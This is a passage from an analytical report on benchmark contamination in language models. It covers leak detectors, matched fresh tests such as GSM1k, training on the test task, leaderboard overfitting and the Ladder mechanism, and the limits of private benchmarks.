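Researchers usually rate such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a text from the training data higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) tried to separate whole training datasets from unseen ones in 13 open models. Min-K% reached an AUROC of 78.5%, and the simple average reached 75.7%.

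### The order test

Oren and colleagues designed a test that checks whether a model favors the order in which a benchmark lists its items. The tester can set the false-alarm rate in advance. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file would give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one only by chance. A model that trained on the file may have learned the published order and so favor it.

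The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the test set. The tester joins all the items into one long text, computes its log-probability, and repeats this for many random shuffles:

**p = (number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order + 1) ÷ (number of shuffles + 1)**

If the model gives the published order a higher probability than any of 99 shuffles, p is 0.01, meaning a clean model would do this only 1% of the time. Very small p-values would take an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also offer a faster version. It divides the test into, say, 50 groups of neighbouring items and shuffles only within groups. For each group, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero.

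The researchers tested the method's sensitivity by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data containing ten planted test sets. The faster version of the method detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies of a test set.

Oren and colleagues then checked four public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, against eight benchmarks and found little evidence of leaks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on the science test ARC-Easy, which they treat as borderline. Even if no test material had leaked, at least one of the 31 results would be that low about 3% of the time.

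This test can easily miss a leak if the training data contains the questions in another order, one at a time or in paraphrase. False alarms occur if the published order isn't arbitrary. Oren and colleagues had to set aside 14 parts of MMLU because the test flagged them even for models that could not have trained on MMLU. The same problem may affect *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a multilingual study that applied the order test and reported contamination in 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. One benchmark it names, XQuAD, has several questions in a row about the same passage. Shuffling separates those questions, which alone could make the text less probable.

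### Completing a question from its first part

A simpler approach is to give the model the beginning of a test question and see whether it writes the rest word for word. This needs only the model's written output, so it works on commercial models too. (OpenAI's memory probe of SWE-bench Verified was an elaborate relative of this method.)

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used it to investigate an odd result. Other researchers had trained Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning with random rewards, and its score had risen on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The same training barely helped Llama 3.1, or made it worse. Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the problems, so they showed both models the first 60% of each question. For comparison, they did the same with the May 2025 version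 of LiveMathBench, which is newer than Qwen2.5.

| | MATH-500: completed the question exactly | MATH-500: gave the right answer | LiveMathBench: completed the question exactly | LiveMathBench: gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The two comparisons make this unusually strong evidence. If Qwen could guess the endings because it was good at mathematics, it should have guessed some on LiveMathBench. If the endings in MATH-500 were simply predictable, Llama should have completed more of them. The figures don't show how much Qwen's score was inflated, because the model might have solved many of these problems without having seen them.

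The results are also less conclusive about the random rewards. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems by computer and found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement on them, which supports their explanation. But these problems were long sums with decimal answers, quite unlike competition problems, and the training gave partial credit for near misses. Part of the original gain was also unrelated to leaks. Qwen scored poorly at first because the testers wrapped each question in a chat format, and much of the training only taught it to cope with that format.

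A model that can't complete a test question may still have been trained on leaked material. Singh's experiments with arbitrary keys, for example, produced models that could use a leaked answer on a reworded task. A correct completion doesn't prove a leak either, because a short ending may be easy to guess. When given 80% of each MATH-500 question, Llama completed 17.8% of the questions exactly, though some of those completions may have come from memory.

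Predictability is a bigger problem when the tester hides only a word or an answer option. Reddy M and Karmakar did this with their 513 MMLU questions and concluded that six models had memorised an average of 72.5% of them. They flagged a question if a model filled in one missing word of it or matched at least half the words of a missing wrong option. People can often guess a missing word from context. Reddy M and Karmakar compared the missing-word results with the success rate of picking words at random from the vocabulary, which is far too low a baseline. Testing the models on new questions, as Wu and colleagues did, would have shown how often they succeed without any memory of the question.

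### Watching how examples change confidence

Zawalski and colleagues, at Nvidia, propose a method called CoDeC, which they presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It measures how the probability of a test item changes when the prompt also contains another item from the same benchmark. For a benchmark the model hasn't seen, the extra item usually helps, because it shows the style and subject. A model that trained on the benchmark already has this information, and the extra text tends to disrupt its recall. For each item x, the tester computes

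**Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after another item − average log-probability of x alone**

and the CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ(x) is negative. If 850 items out of 1,000 become less probable, the score is 85%. About 100 items are enough for a fairly stable estimate.

In the comparison where Min-K% had an AUROC of 78.5%, CoDeC reached 99.9%. The task was in some ways easy, since the training datasets included large collections such as scientific papers, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news. A leaked benchmark, by contrast, may appear only a few times in a model's training data. In a second experiment, which is more relevant to leaks, the researchers fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, and CoDeC's score always rose above 90%.

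CoDeC also responds to paraphrases and similar material, so it is harder to evade than an n-gram search, but a high score doesn't prove that the test itself leaked. Zawalski and colleagues regard scores above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but very varied ones can reach 60%, so the researchers advise comparing several models on the same benchmark. Most of the more than 40 recent models they examined scored well below the warning level on common benchmarks.

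### Matched fresh tests and the case of GSM1k

The most direct way to measure how much a score is inflated is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one and compare the model's results on both. This requires only ordinary access to the model. The main difficulty is that a lower score on the new test might only mean that the new test is harder.

The classic example is GSM1k, though it is now dated. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to check scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The paper tested models from 2024 or earlier, the best of which already solved more than 90% of GSM8K.

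Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, hired people to write the questions without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new problem with the same number. The team requested problems of each step count in the proportions estimated for GSM8K. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any on which the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then discarded more so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

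Researchers used several checks to see how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k question in a set of five, where the other four came from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. Researchers also tested two models whose training data was older than GSM8K. Each model scored about the same on both tests, but one of them, GPT-2, solved under 1% of either test, so its scores could hardly have shown a difference in difficulty.

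The table shows the gap for several model families, as reported in the revised version of the paper. A positive gap means a higher score on GSM8K.

| Family | Smallest gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 3.5 (34B Chat) | 8.0 (6B Chat) |
| Phi | 1.1 (Phi-3 Mini 128k) | 6.3 (Phi-2) |
| Llama 3 | 1.1 (70B) | 6.2 (8B Instruct) |
| Mistral and Mixtral | −0.1 (Large) | 3.5 (Medium) |
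| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | −1.2 (GPT-4) | 0.9 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| Claude | −2.2 (Claude 3 Opus) | 0.9 (Claude 3 Haiku) |
| Gemini | −3.8 (1.5 Flash) | 0.6 (1.5 Pro) |

Many of these gaps could be due to chance. With tests of this size, the standard error of a gap is about 2 points for a model that solves half the problems and 1.2 points for one that solves 90%. The paper's p-values also make individual gaps look more certain than they are, because they are one-tailed but labeled two-tailed. A pattern across a model family is better evidence than the gap for any single model. Gaps also depend on the prompt. A different set of worked examples reduced the gap for Llama 3 8B Instruct from 6.2 points to 2.3.

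A gap combines two things:

**gap = inflation on the old test + extra difficulty of the new one**

Extra difficulty should lower the scores of all models of similar ability, whereas inflation affects only some. Claude 3 Haiku and Phi-3 Mini 4k had almost the same score on GSM8K, 78.5% and 78.8%. On GSM1k, Haiku lost 0.9 points and Phi lost 4.0. Harder questions can't easily explain the 3-point difference between these drops, although chance might. The human solvers' results and the higher GSM1k scores of several strong models suggest that GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier. In that case, the drops slightly understate the inflation.

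The strongest models had very small gaps. GPT-4o, the best of them, scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k. This doesn't show that its training data was clean, because a leak can barely raise the score of a model that already solves nearly every problem. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation. Mistral Large had no gap, although most of the company's smaller models did, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for only one model.

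A large gap does not prove a leak either. Across models, the gap was only loosely related to the probability they assigned to the GSM8K questions, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Mixtral 8x22B assigned them the lowest probability of any model and its Instruct version assigned the highest, yet the two had similar gaps of 2.0 and 2.6 points. Developers can also create a gap by training on similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that does best on GSM8K. A fresh test measures the combined inflation from all these causes.

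A fresh test also becomes less reliable over time. The team promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, and newer models may have trained on it. Some benchmarks address this by continuously adding new questions.

### Why reasoning models are harder to check

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, presented at ICLR 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models they had contaminated themselves. For each of six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, they trained the models on half the questions and measured how well the detectors could tell this half from the other.

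In the first scenario, the leak happens while an ordinary model is learning to reason. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on test questions with worked solutions from a stronger model, then briefly trained it with reinforcement learning on other problems. In the second, the leak happens in the final fine-tuning of a finished reasoning model. The table gives average AUROC for three of the detectors. LiRA compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, and CDD flags answers that vary too little between attempts.

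| Detector | First scenario, before reinforcement learning | First scenario, after it | Second scenario, average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% | 60.4% |
| Min-K% | 75.0% | 61.3% | 58.1% |
| CDD | 55.8% | 55.3% | 52.0% |

The score inflation lasted longer than the evidence for it. In the first scenario, the leak initially added 8.8 points to the average score. After reinforcement learning, the model still scored 5.0 points higher than one given the same training without the leak. (Wang and colleagues give 7.1 points, but they compare against a model that had no reinforcement learning.) In the second scenario, scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points.

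Most of the detectors rely on a difference in probability between text the model has seen and text it hasn't. Reinforcement learning made the models more confident in general, and the difference shrank. Wang and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which is standard in many reinforcement learning algorithms and limits how far a single update can change the model. Routine training may therefore weaken the evidence of a leak even if the developer doesn't know about the leak.

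In the second scenario, the models' confidence rose by a similar amount on the unseen half of the questions. They seem to have learned how to solve problems of that type, not just the particular solutions. Spiesberger and colleagues similarly found that training on half of a benchmark raised accuracy on both halves. The detectors also had to work without the reasoning text used in training, which developers don't normally release.

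An AUROC of 60% is of little use for deciding whether one question leaked. Even a weak signal becomes more useful when combined over hundreds of questions, but a tester would need a comparison set known to be clean and otherwise just like the test. The study tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters and did not include CoDeC among its ten detectors, so it is unclear whether CoDeC does better here. Wang and colleagues ask developers to release versions of their models from earlier stages of training, so that outsiders can run the tests before the signal fades.

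### Rewording and noise

Tests that compare answers rather than probabilities might avoid this problem. Two audits from 2026 do this, but neither can distinguish contamination from simpler explanations.

Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions, once in different words and once with indirect descriptions in place of names. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on those with indirect descriptions. They took the drop as a sign that models rely on familiar wording. But the new versions may have been harder, since an indirect description adds a step, or GPT-4o may have made mistakes in rewriting them. GPT-4o's own score rose by 8.9 points on the reworded questions. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original four-option questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which looks like a fault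 in how its answers were extracted.

Rewording test questions can catch a memorised text, as in the MATH experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, but it can also miss a memorised fact, as in Singh's experiments.

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), Song, Yan and colleagues looked for signs of leaked test material by corrupting the questions. One copy of a model passed a question to a second copy, which had to answer without seeing the original. In the control condition, the first copy passed on the whole question. In the noisy condition, between one and nine copies each deleted part of the question, rewrote it and added irrelevant material. They argue that noise should not improve scores, so a higher score in the noisy condition suggests that fragments of the question triggered recall of the test. With eight noisy versions, 10 of 12 models scored higher than in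 the control condition.

But eight damaged versions may together contain more of the question than one supposedly complete version, because each leaves out something different. In the fairer comparison, which used a single noisy version, only 5 of the 12 models beat the control, and more answers changed from right to wrong (150) than from wrong to right (112). The experiment also used only 100 questions. Passing on eight complete versions, or running new questions through the same procedure, would help show whether memory affected the results.

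### How often a flagged model is really contaminated

Even a good detector can produce many false alarms if leaks are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditor runs 1,000 checks, each on one model and one benchmark, and 10% of them involve a real leak. The detector catches 80% of leaks (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of clean cases (its false-positive rate).

Of the 100 contaminated cases, the detector flags 80. Of the 900 clean ones, it flags 45. So 80 of the 125 flags are correct:

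**(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%**

More than a third of the flagged cases are clean, although the false-positive rate is only 5%. If 2% of cases were contaminated, the share of flags that are correct would fall to about 25%. For the same reason, a p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean a 95% chance of a leak.

If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 97% of the cases flagged by both would be real leaks. But the mistakes probably overlap, because a predictable question can cause false positives in several methods.

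The results are very different for a detector close to chance. If it catches only 10% of leaks, with the same 5% false-positive rate, 18% of its flags are correct. Of the cases it clears, 9.5% are contaminated, compared with 10% of all cases.

### Reading a positive, a negative or a missing result

A positive result means different things under different detection methods. If a model recites old questions but not new ones, it has almost certainly seen the old ones. A high CoDeC score suggests that the model trained on the test or on very similar data. A lower score on a matched fresh test is evidence that the original score is too high, whatever the reason. Exposure alone doesn't establish that a score is too high. The Llemma models, for instance, had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data but showed hardly any gap between GSM8K and GSM1k, a matched fresh test.

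Dropping the flagged questions and recalculating the score changes the test, and becomes unreliable when contamination is moderate or severe (Chai, Zhe and Sakuma, 2026, *When Benchmarks Leak*). The paper instead proposes making small changes to the model's internal representation of each question, to steer the model away from memorised answers. This requires access to the model's internals and a less contaminated model for comparison, so few buyers could use it.

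A negative result rules out only the kinds of leak that the method can detect. A clean order test makes it less likely that the model saw many copies of the file in its published order, but it may still have seen paraphrases. For reasoning models, a negative result from a likelihood test means very little. A small gap between scores on the public test and a well-matched fresh one is more useful, because it suggests that any leak inflated the public score by no more than roughly the margin of error.

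A model that nobody has tested for leakage may still have trained on the benchmark's questions. Dates can help, because a model can't have trained on questions written after its training data was complete. For an older public benchmark with no fresh test and no published check of the training data, a reader can't tell how much of the score comes from leakage.

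## Training towards a test without its answers, and what hidden tests prevent

A developer can raise a benchmark score without seeing the test items. They can train the model on other tasks of the same form, so that it learns the format and the usual kinds of problem. They can also run many versions of the model on the same test and keep the one that scores best, because each score reveals a little about the answers. Hiding the items doesn't stop training on similar tasks, and it limits repeated testing only if the host also limits the number of attempts.

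### The same preparation for every model

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training "training on the test task", and they regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Qwen's developers did this by mixing instructions and example answers into the pretraining data, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 after extensively comparing how different mixtures affected benchmark scores.

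To measure the effect, the researchers tested 56 open models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. All were base models, which have gone through pretraining only. The researchers split them at November 2023, because technical reports began to describe such practices at about that time. They then compared older and newer models at equal pretraining compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that pretraining took:

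**accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN**

Here C is compute, and c is the threshold below which models score no better than chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how far newer models lead older ones at equal compute. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The proposed correction is to give every model the same task training before comparing them. For MMLU, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the gap between older and newer models on each test was half a point, indistinguishable from zero. The older models had gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already received similar training.

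They also reproduced the gap by giving task training to one set of older models and withholding it from an identical set. The trained set scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. The gap closed when they trained both sets.

Leaked questions could also have produced the newer models' lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues varied the question format. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists the options and the model picks one. In the cloze version, the prompt leaves the options out, and the model's answer is whichever option it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. The table shows the gap in points between newer and older models.

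| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.8 | about 7 | 0.5 |

If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have done better in both formats. They did better only when the prompt listed the options, so most of their advantage on MMLU seems to be skill at multiple choice. At equal compute, they apparently had no more knowledge than the older models.

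The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model some mathematics, and the newer models may have learned the same mathematics from similar material in pretraining. In that case, giving every model the same training removed a real advantage of the newer ones, though one that took little training to gain. Task training can also help a model use knowledge it already has. On MMLU, older models did no better than chance until they reached about the size of Pythia 6.9B. After training on 64,000 practice questions, models as small as Pythia 410M scored above chance, and that many questions are unlikely to have taught them the contents of 57 school and university subjects.

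Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured progress as the improvement in the best accuracy available for a given amount of compute. Their correction shrank the progress since November 2023 about sixfold on MMLU and fivefold on GSM8K. Models may have improved more than this overall, because developers were also using much more compute. Some newer models also needed less compute to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train but is almost nine times as large.

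The researchers compare their correction to how the organisers of the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City handled altitude. The city is 2,340 metres above sea level, which gave an advantage to runners who had trained at altitude, so the organisers let everyone train at altitude. The correction works less well for commercial models, because outsiders often can't fine-tune them, and certainly can't start from the base model.

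### Practice environments and familiar puzzles

AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can practise in environments that resemble a benchmark. Each environment typically contains a task, a computer system to work in and an automatic check of the result. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items to check for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The items came from a range of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line.

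That is a more thorough search for leaks than most, but it can't show how far the resulting skill extends. A model could practise on 1,535 original tasks and still get used to one benchmark's style of instruction and checking. The gain from such practice may be narrow, like the gains Spiesberger and colleagues got by training on half of a benchmark.

The organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning, think that familiarity with a format has affected even their hidden tests. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the organisers base official scores on puzzles they have never published. Memorising the public puzzles should therefore help little.

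In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that this protection has weakened. Reasoning models can adapt to problems somewhat different from their training data, so knowledge of the public puzzles can help with hidden ones if the two sets are similar enough. As evidence, they quote the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one puzzle. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the standard ARC colours for those numbers.

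The model had almost certainly trained on ARC material, which is hardly improper, since the organisers publish 400 puzzles to teach the format. The quotation doesn't show that this knowledge helped it find the rule. Chollet and colleagues believe it does help, but they can't say by how much, or whether Google trained the model on ARC material on purpose. Giving models the same hidden puzzles in an unfamiliar notation might provide a rough estimate of how much it helps.

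Some competitors openly prepared for the format. The team that won the 2025 contest relied heavily on synthetic training data and scored 24% on the fully private puzzles without needing any leaked puzzles.

### How repeated testing gives away answers

A developer who can't see a test's answers may still see the model's scores on it. If a change to the model raises the score, the developer keeps it, so the next version depends partly on the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that this leak comes through the evaluator rather than the training data.

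The size of the possible error depends on whether the developer chooses the models before seeing any scores. Suppose somebody fixes k models in advance and tests them on n randomly drawn items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the chance that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε:

**probability ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)**

The error therefore grows roughly as √(log k ÷ n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of items, so adding models increases it very slowly. With 1,000 items and 100 models, there is a 95% probability that all the scores are within 6.4 points of the truth. With 10,000 models, the margin is only 8 points.

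When each model depends on earlier scores, the error can grow as fast as **√(k ÷ n)**. A simple attack on a test with yes-or-no answers achieves this rate. The attacker submits many lists of random answers and keeps only those that score above 50%, which match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. The attacker then submits the majority answer among these lists for each item.

The following table gives approximate expected scores on a test with 1,000 items. The true ability is 50% throughout, because the attacker never reads the questions.

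| Random lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% |

Picking the best list relies only on luck, and the gain soon levels off. The vote keeps improving because it combines the small amount of information in each score. No honest developer works this way, but one who tries hundreds of changes and combines those that happened to raise the score is doing something similar on a smaller scale.

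Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism to limit this leak. The test's host chooses a step size, say one percentage point. If a new submission beats the team's best published score by more than one step, the host publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, the host repeats the old score. The published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions the team makes. The attacker can no longer tell a random list that scores 50.5% from one that scores 49.5%, and so doesn't know which lists to keep.

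With a well-chosen step, the Ladder keeps the error of the published best score to at most about (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3), up to a constant factor, for k submissions and n test items. The number of submissions hardly affects this bound, but the test must be very large for the bound to be useful. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), guaranteeing an error of at most one point takes about a million items. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the rate to about n^(−0.4) with a randomised version, which by the same rough arithmetic would need about 100,000. Many language-model benchmarks have only a few hundred items. The Ladder may do better in practice than its guarantee, since nobody had found an attack that produced an error as large as the bound.

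A team can also defeat the basic version by opening a new account for every submission. Blum and Hardt suggest fixing this by keeping a separate Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of for each team. Neither version helps if the answers are public, because developers can then score their own models as often as they like.

### Why reuse has usually done little damage

Results in practice have been much better than the theoretical worst case. In 2019, researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that the field had reused for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' rankings stayed roughly the same.

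Each point of improvement on the old test went with more than a point of improvement on the new one. If repeated testing had caused the drop, models that gained their last few points by fitting the old test should have lost those points on the new one. The researchers concluded that their new images were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the originals. Their result also shows that a test can predict accuracy on new data poorly and still rank models well.

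In the same year, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. During each competition, entrants could repeatedly check their scores on a public leaderboard. A separate test, used only once, decided the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little sign of substantial overfitting, even though the competition gave entrants a strong incentive to chase the public score.

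One explanation, from Mania, Miller and colleagues in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, is that the models people submit make similar predictions, so their scores differ less by chance and selecting the best one inflates the score less. On a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, two models that guess independently typically differ by about 2.2 points by chance. If they give the same answer to 95% of the questions, the typical chance difference is only 0.7 points. The attack works so well partly because its random lists are independent of each other.

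Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses, such as how fast a model learns. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the textbook rule against tuning them on the test set, using MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and three language tasks. Scores rose, but often by less than the variation from other sources of noise. In many cases, tuning on the test set led to exactly the same model as tuning on separate data, and the rankings hardly changed.

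This is reassuring if all developers tune to a similar extent, but less so if one tunes heavily and its rivals don't, because even a small gain can then change the rankings. Choosing hyperparameters also adapts a model to a test less than choosing its training data does. Kaggle entrants all receive the same training set, while language-model developers each assemble their own. The results on task training show that such differences in data can change rankings a great deal.

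Although Hardt co-wrote both the Kaggle study and the work on model similarity, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", and quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that researchers published more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, and that its rankings still largely agree with those on ImageNet. For language models, however, Hardt and his co-authors argue that rankings mean little until every model has had the same preparation.

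### What hidden and fresh tests can stop

Secrecy, new items and limited feedback address different problems.

| How the score rises | Hidden items | Fresh items | The Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items leak into training | Prevent this until the items escape | Prevent this for models trained earlier | No effect |
| Developers practise on similar tasks | Little effect | Little effect | No effect |
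| Developers test repeatedly on the same items | Help if the host restricts attempts | Cancel most of the gain | Limits the gain |

Fresh items can expose memorisation very clearly. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early test in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces and 0 out of 10 recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, but a slight difference in difficulty could hardly explain a result like that. (GSM1k, the matched test of school arithmetic, found much smaller gaps.)

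LiveBench, a general test of language models, and LiveCodeBench, a test of programming, get this protection by adding new material over time. But this year's scores aren't directly comparable with last year's unless the host reruns the older models. Some benchmarks go further and ask people to write items that current models get wrong. Hardt's department has proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

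Hidden test questions rarely stay completely hidden. Truong and colleagues contrast AI tests with the SAT, the American college admission test, where pupils see the questions once and forget most of them. The developer of a commercial AI model receives every question in full and can keep it.

The ARC Prize organisers deal with this by keeping two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. They call one "semi-private" because commercial services have received its puzzles and may have leaked them. They use the other, which is fully private, to decide the competition. Testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers would expose the fully private puzzles, so many of the models that buyers care about most can't be tested with the best protection.

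Secrecy also makes a test's mistakes harder to find. If a hidden test had the same faults as SWE-bench Verified, outsiders would see only the scores. Truong and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest when a company runs a private benchmark while selling access or advice to the firms it ranks, since it could shape the test to suit its clients.

They recommend keeping the questions and answers private but publishing the design, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT works this way, with published specifications and studies of how well its scores predict university grades. This seems a sensible compromise, although developers could also use a published design to work out what to practise. Errors in the answer key could also go unnoticed unless the host let independent reviewers inspect the questions.

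Truong and colleagues add an argument from economics for keeping some of the scoring rules secret too. In one model, an employer announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting a worker's tasks. The worker then has to spread effort across all the tasks instead of concentrating on the best-paid ones. Hiding the weights of a benchmark's parts could have the same effect on developers. But the model assumes that the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks come easily, and the advantage may disappear under other assumptions.

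### Why private benchmarks also stop separating models

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language benchmarks presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, casts some doubt on whether secrecy helps benchmarks last. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the top models and those models are near the highest score they seem able to reach. By their measure, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. Private benchmarks did no better than public ones, and the researchers advise benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone.

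The comparison is weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. So the finding is compatible with secrecy helping a great deal or making things worse.

The measure itself also needs care. Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the first and fifth model, divide it by its estimated standard error to get R, and calculate

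**saturation = exp(−R²)**

A value near 1 means that the top five models are too close to separate. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of items in the standard error, which treats a 500-item test as if it had about 22 items. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. With all 500 items counted, it would be about 0.14, in their "low" band. They report that only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same band when all items are counted, so the count of 29 depends heavily on using the square root, although the order of the benchmarks remains similar.

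Even a perfect index of this kind could not show whether keeping a test secret had protected it. Five models will bunch together at the top whether they have all mastered the task honestly or all trained on the answers. If only one of them had seen the answers, its lead would make the benchmark look less saturated. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation can reflect real progress, and say it becomes a problem when the test has merely stopped distinguishing between models.

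LiveBench has an index of 0.99, yet the top models in the study scored only about 79%, so their closely bunched scores aren't evidence that they had mastered the tasks. Regular updates to the test also make leaked answers an unlikely cause. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation. The models may have been about equally good, or the test may have been too noisy to reveal the differences.

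The owner of a saturated private benchmark could give models a fresh, matched test. A large drop in scores would suggest leaks or repeated testing. If scores held up, the owner could then test the same skill in an unfamiliar format, where a drop would suggest practice with the original format. It is difficult to change the format without also changing the skill. ARC-AGI-3, for example, replaces the grid puzzles with interactive tasks that also require exploration and planning, so a low score on it doesn't show how much of the earlier success came from knowing the format.

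## Prompts tuned to one test

A developer can also raise a score without any further training, by changing how the test asks its questions and reads the answers. With the same model and the same items, all of the following can vary:

- the instructions, such as whether to reason before answering
- the worked examples placed before the question, and their order
- the order of the answer options
- the layout, such as capital letters, colons and line breaks
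- the form of the answer, such as a letter or a full sentence
- the rule that extracts the answer from the model's output
- the system message, a block of standing instructions that a developer can write for a single benchmark

Some prompt changes affect how much the model computes before it answers, as well as the wording. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), for example, compares five versions of a multiple-choice prompt, one of which tells the model to think step by step and allows it 256 tokens to do so.

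### One question under two scoring rules

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard run by the hosting site Hugging Face noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the testing code. Three programs for running MMLU were in use, with different rules for deciding what the model had answered.

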